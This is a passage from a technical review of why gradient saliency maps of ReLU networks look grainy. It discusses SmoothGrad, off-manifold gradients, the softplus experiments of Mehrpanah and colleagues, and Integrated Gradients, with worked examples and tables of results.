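| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With σ = 1, the explanation is the same on both sides of the breakpoint, but its slope is 25 times smaller than the slope of the ramp, the tenth of a unit where the function makes its whole change. Fifty noisy copies also give a poor estimate of the explanation, because each has only a 4% chance of landing on the ramp. In about 13% of runs none does, and the explanation is exactly zero.

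Integration by parts gives a second formula for the blurred gradient:

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)·ε] / σ²

The right-hand side contains outputs but no derivatives, so kinks that barely change the output have little effect on the blurred gradient. Suppose a function of one input contains a fine zigzag with slopes of 10 and −10 and teeth 0.01 high. The zigzag shifts the plain gradient by 10 or −10, but with σ = 0.1 it shifts the blurred gradient by less than 0.1. Averaging is useful here because it discards slopes that never add up to a noticeable change in the output. But what counts as noticeable depends on σ, which the user chooses. *SmoothGrad* chose it by eye and notes that the best value differs between images.

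Noise with a moderate-looking σ can move a photograph far from the original. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 units. Even if the data manifold had 1,000 dimensions, the part of the noise along it would have a length of only about 3 units. SmoothGrad therefore averages the network's gradients over grainy images that lie off the manifold and may be unlike anything in the training data.

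Some of the noisy copies SmoothGrad uses are not valid images, because the noise pushes pixels outside the permitted range. This happens to a black or white pixel half the time, but almost never to a mid-grey pixel when σ = 0.1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the effect of such samples SmoothGrad's "inherent noise" and puts its share at up to about 12.6% in a simple experiment. By this account, SmoothGrad removes one kind of noise and adds a smaller amount of another.

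Most of the evidence that averaging reveals what the network relies on is visual. *SmoothGrad* inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but had no ground truth to compare them with. Kim and colleagues later ran a numerical test on CIFAR-10. They replaced 10% to 90% of the pixels with a constant value, starting with those a method ranked most important, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly. They then repeated the test starting with the least important pixels, where a good ranking keeps accuracy high. Lower scores are better in both columns.

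| Ranking of pixels | Most important replaced | Least important replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad (Kim and colleagues' own method) | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

SmoothGrad did hardly better than a random ranking. The test is limited because the new networks may use different pixels from the original one, so it measures how much information about the class the pixels contain rather than how the original network used them. Still, the result does not support the idea that a cleaner map has found the important pixels.

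### Leakage through the ReLUs

ReLU could make saliency maps noisy even in the middle of a wide linear region, far from any breakpoint, because it lets every positive signal through whether or not the signal matters for the class. A background pixel has a non-zero gradient only if active neurons connect it to the output. Kim and colleagues propose that ordinary networks do not filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, so in the backward pass gradients reach pixels all over the image.

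Besides the random patch, they tested 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, marking the object and background in each with hand-made or computed masks. They switched off either object or background activations in random order and recorded the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Removing object activations reduced this lead more than removing background activations. In pictures of the layers' activations, however, the network seemed to keep or drop background features about as often as object features. They did not measure this and left it to future work.

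They also followed the gradient backwards through a larger network trained on ImageNet. Irrelevant areas sometimes had only small gradients in the late layers, but these grew as the backward pass multiplied them at each layer. RectGrad interrupts this growth by passing the gradient only through neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds a threshold.

RectGrad's cleaner maps and better scores are weak evidence for leakage, because a threshold removes small contributions whatever their cause. The comparison between object and background is also inconclusive. It shows only that the background matters less than the object, and a network may legitimately use water as evidence of a ship.

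*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses the similar term "feature leakage" for a more specific mistake. In its BlockMNIST images, the useful signal can be in the top or the bottom block. The gradients of ordinary networks also highlight the block without the signal, because other images in the dataset have their signal there. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified version of the task for networks with one hidden layer of infinite width. There is no obvious reason why averaging over noisy copies would correct it, since the neurons that respond to the wrong block are used to classify other images.

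### A component that training never constrained

Another possible explanation is that the training data leave part of the gradient undetermined. Suppose two input features are equal in every training example. The functions x₁ + x₂ and 51x₁ − 49x₂ then make identical predictions on all the training data, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (51, −49). The second gradient is the first plus (50, −50), which is perpendicular to the data manifold, the line x₁ = x₂. This component doesn't affect the training error, so its size depends on the initial weights unless something else in the training procedure shrinks it. Both functions are linear, so they have no breakpoints, and SmoothGrad would return their gradients unchanged.

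Bordt and colleagues split the gradients of image classifiers into a part in the data manifold's tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. They generated their own version of MNIST, so they knew its 10-dimensional manifold exactly. For an ordinary network with over 99% test accuracy, the tangent part had on average 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the gradient's squared length, so the part off the manifold made up roughly 90% of it.

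The tangent part showed strokes and gaps of digits, while the other part consisted of unrelated spots. In a user study with 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never chose the other part. This result is partly to be expected, because the tangent space contains only smooth changes to a digit, so even a random vector from it looks structured, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge. The large share of the gradient outside the tangent space is more informative.

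High accuracy does not prevent this. Bordt and colleagues prove that a one-hidden-layer ReLU classifier can make no errors on the data distribution even though its gradient lies in the tangent space for almost half of the inputs and is orthogonal to it for almost half.

Srinivas and colleagues connect the off-manifold part of the gradient to something measurable without a saliency map. As with the Jacobian norm, the expected squared change in the output under small random noise is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, the expected squared change is proportional to ‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio

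‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

is thus both the off-manifold share of the gradient and the off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity to noise. For 51x₁ − 49x₂ it is 5,000/5,002.

They then trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 using robustness methods, such as penalising large gradients, at increasing strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Ordinary classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. Moderate robustness training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity and left the on-manifold sensitivity roughly constant. Over the same range, the gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients indicate how to make a picture more realistic. When the robustness training was too strong, the classifiers also lost their sensitivity to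 on-manifold changes. Accuracy then fell steeply, and the gradients resembled the diffusion model's less.

This experiment links clean maps to low off-manifold sensitivity more directly than any test above links them to kinks or leakage. But it relies on an estimated manifold and uses the diffusion model as a stand-in for an ideal classifier. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous explanation of why robust training reduces sensitivity more in off-manifold directions. They suggest this is because reducing it there doesn't lower accuracy on the training data.

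### Observations that separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible. The gradient jump at a boundary is a multiple of ∇zⱼ, which can point mostly off the manifold. Breakpoints would then make the unconstrained component vary from image to image. It is still unclear how much of the speckle would remain without breakpoints.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. Copies within one linear region have the same gradient, so the speckle that visibly cancels in the average, which is much of it, must change at region boundaries. But the copies are about 39 units from the image, and the gradient of a smoothly curved network would also vary over that distance. The effect is therefore evidence of curvature, but not specifically of kinks. Separating the two requires networks with smooth activation functions.

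In *SmoothGrad*'s plot, the derivatives fluctuated within noise of standard deviation 0.01, but the clearest maps needed noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. If fluctuations over tiny distances were the whole problem, averaging over tiny distances should have been enough to produce clear maps. However, nearby copies of an image may have correlated gradients, so that averaging them removes little of the fluctuation. Averaging many more copies at a small σ would test this.

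*SmoothGrad* also found that its method helped most when the object had a uniform background, and it suggests a possible alternative cause, that noise affects some textures differently from others.

Results from robust training don't show which explanation is right, because robust training changes several things at once. Srinivas and colleagues found lower off-manifold sensitivity in robust networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found fewer linear pieces. Either change could make the maps cleaner. Adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps in *SmoothGrad*, but that result leaves the same question open.

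An experiment by Srinivas and colleagues provides evidence against the simplest form of leakage. They added an irrelevant letter A to MNIST images, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. Even an ordinary ResNet18 reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, so it had learned to filter out some of the irrelevant signal. The robust network filtered out much more.

Changes during training could provide more decisive evidence. Bordt and colleagues found that gradients are initially no better aligned with the tangent space than random vectors, align quickly in the first steps, and then become less aligned as the network fits the labels more closely. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, the density of boundaries near the data usually fell at first and then rose until the network fitted the training data. The two patterns match, but they come from different networks,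 and fitting the labels might cause both. A better test would come much later in training, when the boundaries move away from the images. The maps should become cleaner in that phase if kinks cause the speckle, but need not if the cause is a constant off-manifold component.

On this evidence, breakpoints alone are unlikely to explain noisy saliency maps. A gradient can be noisy without breakpoints, as in the linear examples, and the measured off-manifold component of the gradient is large. Breakpoints more plausibly determine how quickly the noise changes from one image to the next.

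### What a gradient says if its range is unknown

A gradient describes a ReLU network exactly within one region, but a saliency map does not show how far that region extends. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine what a user can learn from an explanation in this situation.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with a set of functions that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction at an input x₀ removes all functions with a different output there, and learning the explanation may remove more. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a combination of predictions that the output at x₀ alone would have allowed. For example, a gradient is informative if the user knows that the function is linear, because the output and gradient at one point then determine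 it everywhere.

If the user knows only that the function is differentiable, its gradient at an input x₀ gives no information about its values at other inputs. For any finite sample of other inputs, one can alter the function inside a tiny ball around x₀ to give it any desired gradient at x₀ without changing its values at the sampled inputs. Limiting how fast the gradient can change helps, but limiting the function's steepness does not.

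The same construction works with ReLU. Suppose the output at x = 0 is 0 and the gradient is 10. Both the function 10x and a network that is zero everywhere except for a zigzag between x = −0.002 and x = 0.002 fit this description. The gradient is a faithful explanation of both, but their outputs at x = 1 are 10 and 0. Günther and colleagues prove that, for differentiable functions, explanations at any finite number of random inputs do not solve this problem.

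The gradient at x₀ is informative if the user also knows the boundaries of the linear regions, because it then gives the function's slope throughout the region containing x₀. Reporting a radius around x₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it is also enough. For a ReLU network, this radius can be the distance to the nearest boundary, within which the gradient is constant.

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's loan example, the approval score of a 30-year-old who earns $50,000 has the gradient (−1.7, 1), and the neuron's weighted sum is 2. The boundary is therefore 2/√(1.7² + 1²) ≈ 1.01 units away, where a unit is one year of age or $1,000 of income. Because this distance is more than 1, the applicant can conclude that earning $1,000 more would raise the score by exactly 1. The gradient alone would not be enough to determine the score at any other income.

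The theorems are limited to tabular data that can occur anywhere in the input space, unlike photographs, which lie on a thin manifold. They also cover only what a user can conclude with certainty. Someone who knows that ordinary training rarely produces isolated zigzags can reasonably expect more from a gradient than the theorems guarantee. Günther and colleagues themselves consider explanations useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

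They also stress that an explanation can be informative without being useful. An image classifier could report the distance to its nearest boundary with every saliency map. If that distance were 0.005, the guarantee would cover changing one colour value by one brightness step, but not changing two values by one step each, which is a change of length 0.0055.

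## Experiments with smoothed ReLU networks

If kinks make gradient maps grainy, networks without kinks should have cleaner maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch with softplus instead of ReLU. The weights adapt to softplus during training, so the gradient describes the same network that makes the predictions. Swapping the activation function only to compute an explanation gives the gradient of a different network.

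*Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that Dombrowski and colleagues had already trained networks with softplus in 2022, to protect gradient explanations from manipulation. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead measured how grainy the explanation maps were and offered a theory of why ReLU makes them grainier.

### Measuring graininess

Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness that run across it in different directions. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture, and its power is the square of its amplitude. The power spectrum lists the picture's power at each frequency. Broad patches of light and dark have most of their power at low frequencies, while speckle has much of its power at high frequencies because neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

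Mehrpanah and colleagues average the spectrum of a saliency map over all directions, scale it to a total of 1 and call the result S(ω), where ω is the frequency. They then compute the expected frequency:

EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω

Suppose a map consists of a broad wave that repeats twice and a fine ripple that repeats 50 times and has half the amplitude. The broad wave has four times the ripple's power, or 80% of the total, so adding the ripple raises the expected frequency from 2 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6.

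Before computing the spectrum, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each pixel's gradient value with its rank within the map, so a network cannot get a lower expected frequency just by having smaller gradients overall. But ranking also amplifies faint pixel-to-pixel variation. If the object covers 10% of a photograph and the background gradients are a thousand times weaker than the object's, the map looks clean, but 90% of the ranks belong to background pixels. They acknowledge that the ranks are very sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they average over 1,000 images to compensate.

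### The explanation gap

Methods such as SmoothGrad in effect compute the gradient of a surrogate f̃ instead of the network f. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), a companion paper, supports treating many of these methods as low-pass filters, which keep low frequencies and remove high ones. Taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies relative to low ones because it multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency. For example, the ripple 0.01·sin(100x) changes the output by at most 0.01 but the gradient by up to 1. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 shrinks this ripple by a factor of e⁵⁰, effectively removing it, but keeps 99.5% of the slow wave sin(x).

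Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For other methods, the surrogate is usually implicit, so they do not measure G directly. They argue that surrogates mainly remove high frequencies, and use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in:

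ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(explanation)|

For SmoothGrad, ΔEF is unnecessary as a stand-in for G, because the SmoothGrad map is itself an estimate of ∇f̃. ΔEF can also be zero when G is large. If an explanation reverses the sign of every score, G is four times the squared length of the gradient, but ΔEF is zero because the grain is the same. Mirroring the map also leaves ΔEF at zero, although the bright pixels are now on the wrong side of the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure does not change under shifts and rotations. That is reasonable for measuring grain, but a faithful explanation has to mark the right pixels, so ΔEF is better understood as the amount by which a method changes the grain.

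### The network as a sum of kernels

The theory has to connect two kinds of frequency. The first describes how the network's output varies as pixel values change, and breakpoints affect it directly. The second describes how a saliency map varies from one pixel position to the next, which people see as speckle. The two need not be related, since even a linear classifier can have a speckled map. The main theorem of Mehrpanah and colleagues states that the high-frequency tails of the two spectra are proportional if neighbouring pixels in the data are strongly correlated.

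The argument starts by replacing the network with a kernel model. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. For very wide networks in the kernel regime, the relevant kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. The trained network is then a weighted sum with one term for each training image:

f(x) = α₁·k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·k(x, xₙ)

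Mehrpanah and colleagues next replace the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, e^(−|x − x′|), citing earlier work that found the two similar under certain conditions. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at x = x′, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1. They treat a ReLU network as a sum of such peaks, each centred on a training image. Their example of a smoother kernel is the Gaussian, e^(−(x − x′)²), which has a rounded top where the slope passes gradually through zero.

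The sharp peak comes from the way ReLU neurons switch on and off. In a layer with random weights and no biases, if the angle between two inputs is θ, a fraction θ/π of the neurons are on for one input and off for the other. This fraction is proportional to θ, even when θ is very small, so the similarity starts falling at a constant rate as soon as the inputs differ.

Not every wide ReLU network behaves this way. The cubic spline that Sahs and colleagues derived for networks with one input has no kinks at the training points or anywhere else.

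### Where two images cross

The proof keeps only one training image and compares its brightness curve with that of the explained image along a line of positions τ. The curves cross at τ*, where their difference is zero and the kernel peaks. Near τ*, the difference is roughly a·(τ − τ*) for some constant a. Moving along the line past τ* therefore has the same effect as moving a pixel value past the kernel's peak, and the kink in the kernel becomes a jump in the saliency map.

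With k̂ as the kernel's Fourier transform, the power spectrum of the map falls like

ω²·|k̂(ω)|² / a²

At high frequencies, this is proportional to 1/ω² for the Laplace kernel and falls faster than any power of ω for the Gaussian kernel. The theory therefore predicts more fine grain for the Laplace kernel, which is the sharper of the two.

If the curves never cross, the derivation produces no jump. This could happen if a photograph of a snowfield were brighter than a night scene at every pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume at least one crossing when there are many training images, and they say they assume it mainly for convenience.

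The argument depends on transitions away from the training data because the kernel model puts every sharp peak exactly on a training image, while the image to be explained is usually new. Without a crossing, nothing in the model implies that a sharp transition affects the new image. The claim about surrounding regions concerns real networks, not the kernel model, so it supports the assumption but is not part of the proof.

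A row of four pixels shows a more serious problem. The last three columns give the kernel's gradient at each pixel, up to a constant factor per column.

| Pixel | Explained image | Training image | Laplace, pixel by pixel | Laplace, overall distance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

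The images cross between pixels 2 and 3. The proof applies the kernel to the difference at one position at a time, which is valid for a Laplace kernel that sums the absolute differences over all pixels. The gradient of that kernel depends only on the sign of the difference at each pixel, so it jumps at the crossing. But Mehrpanah and colleagues define their kernels by the overall distance between two images. The gradient of their Laplace kernel, like that of the Gaussian, is proportional to the difference itself, so it does not jump at the crossing. With one training image, the sharp Laplace kernel and the smooth Gaussian kernel therefore give the same map up to scale, and their expected frequencies are identical after ranking.

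The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network without biases depends on the lengths of the two images and the angle between them, so its gradient does not jump at a crossing either. With many training images, the saliency map is a weighted sum of images. It can be grainy if large weights cancel the smooth parts, a possibility the proof doesn't cover. A convolutional network compares small patches and may behave more like the pixel-by-pixel kernel, but the theorem uses the general kernel.

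The proof also assumes that both images and the network's learned features vary gradually from pixel to pixel. Mehrpanah and colleagues concede that nobody has proved this for learned features, and that the assumption excludes sharp changes such as edges. Yet they suspect that networks' reliance on edges causes some of the high-frequency power they measured. The theorem is therefore best read as motivation for the experiments, not as evidence for their results.

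### Checking the smoothing lemma

A separate lemma states that blurring ReLU with a Gaussian makes the neural tangent kernel smoother. The Gaussian has precision β (variance 1/β), so a large β means little blur and an infinite β gives back ReLU.

The proof considers one neuron's pre-activations for two inputs. Over random weights, each pre-activation has variance σ², and their correlation is c. The kernel depends on the average product of the neuron's two outputs and that of its two slopes. Blurring the activation function affects these averages in the same way as adding independent noise to each pre-activation, so the variance of each should rise from σ² to σ² + 1/β, while the covariance stays at cσ². Mehrpanah and colleagues write σ² + β instead and conclude that a larger β gives a smoother kernel. That conclusion contradicts their statement that a larger β brings the function closer to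 ReLU.

The table shows the correlation between the two noisy pre-activations when the two inputs are identical (c = 1) and σ² = 1.

| β | With σ² + β, as printed | With σ² + 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Infinite (ReLU) | 0 | 1 |

With the correct variance, the lemma's conclusion still holds, and the direction agrees with the experiments. The ReLU kernel has a sharp peak only where the correlation is exactly 1. With any finite β, the correlation stays below 1 even for identical inputs, so the top of the kernel is rounded. The workshop paper *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour) repeats the reversed direction in an appendix, although its main text gives the correct one.

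The step from blurred ReLU to softplus needs a smaller correction. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the Gaussian's precision as proportional to the β of softplus, but matching the width of the two bends gives a standard deviation of about 1.8/β for the blur, so the precision is proportional to β². For β = 0.9, the value in their main comparison, the standard deviation is about 2. If a neuron's pre-activation usually lies between −1 and 1, its slope then varies only between 0.29 and 0.71, instead of switching between 0 and 1. Softplus at this setting therefore makes each neuron much closer to linear.

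### Results for convolutional networks

The main experiments used convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation, which could have obscured the effect of the activation function. Within each dataset, the networks had the same architecture and training settings except for β. Training stopped once a network reached a fixed validation accuracy. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the approximate range of expected frequencies that Mehrpanah and colleagues plotted for different values of β, using ten random initialisations.

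| Dataset | Image size | Depth | Accuracy at which training stopped | Range of expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28 | 3 | 80% | 0.00225–0.00325 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 4 | 70% | 0.0022–0.0028 |
| Imagenette | 112 × 112 | 5 | 60% | 0.0006–0.0007 |
| Imagenette | 224 × 224 | 5 | 60% | 0.000325–0.000425 |

The values can be meaningfully compared only within one dataset and architecture. In all four cases, the expected frequency rose with β on average, as predicted.

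The next table compares explanation methods on Imagenette. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe its values as scaled by 10⁴. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from a late convolutional layer and enlarges it to the image's size. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass.

| Method | ReLU: EF | ReLU: ΔEF | Softplus, β = 0.9: EF | Softplus, β = 0.9: ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
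| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Training with softplus lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient by 48%. SmoothGrad lowered it by 27% on the ReLU network but only slightly further on the softplus network. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but it did not lower the expected frequency. A likely reason is that it usually multiplies the average by the pixel values, which adds the photograph's texture to the map.

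The zero gap of guided backpropagation on the softplus network is probably an artefact of the software. Mehrpanah and colleagues used the Captum library, whose guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLU modules. A softplus network has none, so Captum returns the plain gradient.

The two sets of Imagenette results do not agree well. In the plot for 224 by 224 images, the lowest expected frequency is only about a quarter below the highest, compared with a fall of 48% in the comparison of methods. The scales also differ by a factor of ten, since 0.00039 × 10⁴ is 3.9, not 0.390. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain neither difference, which leaves the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

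The plain gradient's zero gap on the softplus network shows only that the gradient is faithful to that network, which is different from the ReLU network it replaces. The softplus network's cleaner map therefore doesn't help someone who has to explain the decisions of a ReLU network already in use.

### Kinks or tight bends

Expected frequency rose gradually with β among the softplus networks, even though none of them has a kink. If graininess depended only on whether a network has kinks, these networks should all have had similarly clean maps, with a clear step up to ReLU. The experiments therefore support a broader claim than the one about breakpoints, that tighter bends make gradient maps grainier, with kinks as the extreme case.

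This also fits the limited resolution of saliency maps. The theorem describes how the spectrum falls as frequency grows without limit, but a map 224 pixels wide cannot show a horizontal wave that repeats more than 112 times. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that their analysis assumes continuous images and needs adapting to each resolution. At the frequencies a map can show, a very tight bend and a true kink may be indistinguishable.

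Because the measure uses ranks, a uniformly smaller gradient cannot explain the result, but a simpler learned function can. With β = 0.9, the neurons are so close to linear that the network may have learned less detailed features, and the map would then be smoother for reasons that have little to do with the ReLU's corner. The experiment also measures only the graininess within each map, not how much the map changes between neighbouring images, which is where breakpoints have their most direct effect.

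### Early stopping and accuracy

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training early because ReLU networks learn faster. The usual ways of choosing initial weights suit ReLU better than softplus, which outputs 0.77 for an input of zero when β = 0.9. Stopping every network at the same accuracy avoids comparing a poorly trained softplus network with a well-trained ReLU network. However, the Imagenette results therefore come from networks that misclassified about 40% of the validation images in a ten-class task. Training time also still differs, since the slower networks need more steps to reach the same accuracy.

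They then trained Imagenette networks without the limit for about 200 epochs, until accuracy levelled off. Networks with a larger β still had more power at high frequencies, but the trend was less clear. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the smoother networks' lower accuracy, which makes the networks harder to compare.

Another possible cause is that training rescaled the softplus networks' weights in a way that partly undid the smoothing, with longer training allowing more rescaling. Comparing weight sizes across values of β would test this.

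The same rescaling shows that, if the weights can take any value, softplus networks of the same size can represent exactly the same functions with every finite β. This undermines a claim in the workshop paper, where Mehrpanah and colleagues expect these functions to form nested sets, with a smaller β allowing fewer functions and ReLU allowing all of them. ReLU networks cannot represent these functions exactly, apart from degenerate cases such as affine functions, because the functions they compute consist of flat pieces. β limits the result of training only through the initial weights, the length of training and any penalty on large weights.

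The workshop paper calls the loss of accuracy "minor" and takes it as evidence that much of a ReLU network's complexity is unnecessary for the task. The conference poster by Mehrpanah and colleagues mentions the loss without calling it minor. Imagenette has only ten classes, so a small loss there does not show how much accuracy smoothing would lose on a task that depends on fine detail.

### Depth, batch normalisation and skip connections

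Mehrpanah and colleagues varied other parts of the network to see whether ReLU's effect depended on them. Imagenette networks with four to seven layers had almost the same spatial power spectra, and at each depth a smaller β gave less high-frequency power. Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients become more erratic with depth. Both findings can be true, because Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of untrained networks at different inputs, while the spatial spectrum measures variation across pixels within a single map.

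The learning rate changed the shape of the curves but not the general pattern, which also held for Imagenette images of four sizes, from 46 by 46 to 224 by 224 pixels. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect. *SmoothGrad* reported that such noise made the maps look sharper, but that judgement was visual, and a map can look sharper without a change in its expected frequency.

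Batch normalisation generally increased the high-frequency power considerably, which fits Humayun and colleagues' finding that it puts more boundaries around the images. Skip connections increased the power slightly, which is harder to reconcile with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that such connections make gradients less noisy. Mehrpanah and colleagues do not resolve this. With or without these components, softplus with β = 1 gave a lower expected frequency than ReLU.

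The poster describes ReLU as the largest contributor to complexity, but this ranking depends on the chosen β. Replacing ReLU with a softplus that bends almost as tightly would hardly change the network, while adding batch normalisation would have the same effect as before. In practice, many standard image classifiers contain batch normalisation and skip connections, but the main experiments left both out.

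### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. Its standard activation function, GELU, is smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a ViT and a ResNet50, both pretrained on ImageNet, and then trained two ViTs from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU. The table gives expected frequencies on the same scale as the comparison of methods above.

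| Method | ResNet50, ImageNet | GELU ViT, ImageNet | ReLU ViT, Imagenette | GELU ViT, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.247 | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.197 |

The ViT trained on ImageNet had a smoother gradient than the ResNet50, but the Imagenette comparison suggests that GELU is not the reason. On Imagenette, the ReLU version had a slightly smoother gradient than the GELU version, contrary to the theory. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the activation function.

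The difference of about 4% is too small to conclude that GELU makes gradients grainier, especially since random initial weights caused visible variation between runs in the convolutional experiments. But GELU also showed no sign of the large benefit that softplus had in convolutional networks. This may be partly because GELU bends over a much shorter range than softplus with β = 0.9, so the two experiments test different amounts of smoothing.

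SmoothGrad left the expected frequency of both Imagenette ViTs unchanged. Averaging over noisy copies reduced the grain for the convolutional ReLU network, and it should have done the same here if rapid changes between neighbouring inputs had caused the grain. Unless the noise was too weak for these networks, most of the grain seems to be common to the noisy copies and so not to come from breakpoints between them.

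### Follow-up work in 2026

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the softplus comparison, and the later papers listed on Mehrpanah's website address other questions. In one of them, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour call the benefits of smoother activation functions "unclear" for architectures such as the ViT, which already use GELU. They add that replacing the activation function can make a network perform worse. Instead, they keep the architecture and train with a larger learning rate, which they link to lower curvature with respect to the input. Their theorem assumes a twice-differentiable loss, which a ReLU network does not have at its breakpoints. They also measure how far an adversarial change to the image can alter the explanation, which is a different property from grain.

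*The Scissors Effect* (2026), a paper about adversarial attacks, independently measures grain as the share of the gradient's log spectrum that lies above half the maximum frequency. This share was 0.37 for a ViT and 0.55 for a ResNet50, which matches the ordering that Mehrpanah and colleagues found. The two networks differ in much more than their activation functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ReLU. The share averaged about 0.48 for ordinary networks and 0.28 for networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that the training method can matter at least as much as the architecture.

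Smooth activation functions have become the norm in new image models, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). The models it tests include two transformers with GELU and two networks with SiLU, another smooth function. Its theory requires a gradient that changes continuously, so for ReLU networks it uses a version blurred with a Gaussian. In its experiments, the proposed method improved the stability of explanations as much on the ReLU-based networks as on the smooth ones.

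## Integrated Gradients and the breakpoints along its path

Smoothing a network to get a cleaner saliency map changes the function that the map describes. Integrated Gradients keeps the network unchanged and averages its gradient over many inputs on a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the input being explained. In a ReLU network, this line can cross thousands of region boundaries, and for images, much of it runs through inputs that are not realistic photographs.

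### Definition and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the way between them. The score is the feature's total change multiplied by its average derivative along the line. The baseline should represent the absence of a signal and have an output near zero. For images, they use a black picture.

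Integrated Gradients is meant to correct cases such as 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where the plain gradient at x = 2 is zero although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. The derivative is 1 between x = 0 and the breakpoint at x = 1, and 0 from there to x = 2. Its average over the path is 1/2, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output.

The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of the derivative times the feature's change, and these changes add up to the total. This argument holds when the output has kinks, but would fail if the output jumped. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to models such as tree ensembles, whose output is constant except where it jumps. The gradient of such a model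 is zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary formula would give every feature a score of zero even if the output changed.

### An exact sum over linear regions

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so the integral is a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute it by splitting the line into pieces with their ExactLine algorithm, multiplying the change in a feature over each piece by the derivative with respect to that feature, and adding the products. This works for the network's raw scores but not for softmax probabilities, whose gradient varies within a region.

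In their loan example, the line runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. The gradient of the approval score with respect to age and income is (0, 0) on the first third of the line and (−1.7, 1) on the rest. With the first applicant as the baseline, the scores are

age: 10 × (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−1.7)) = −11.33

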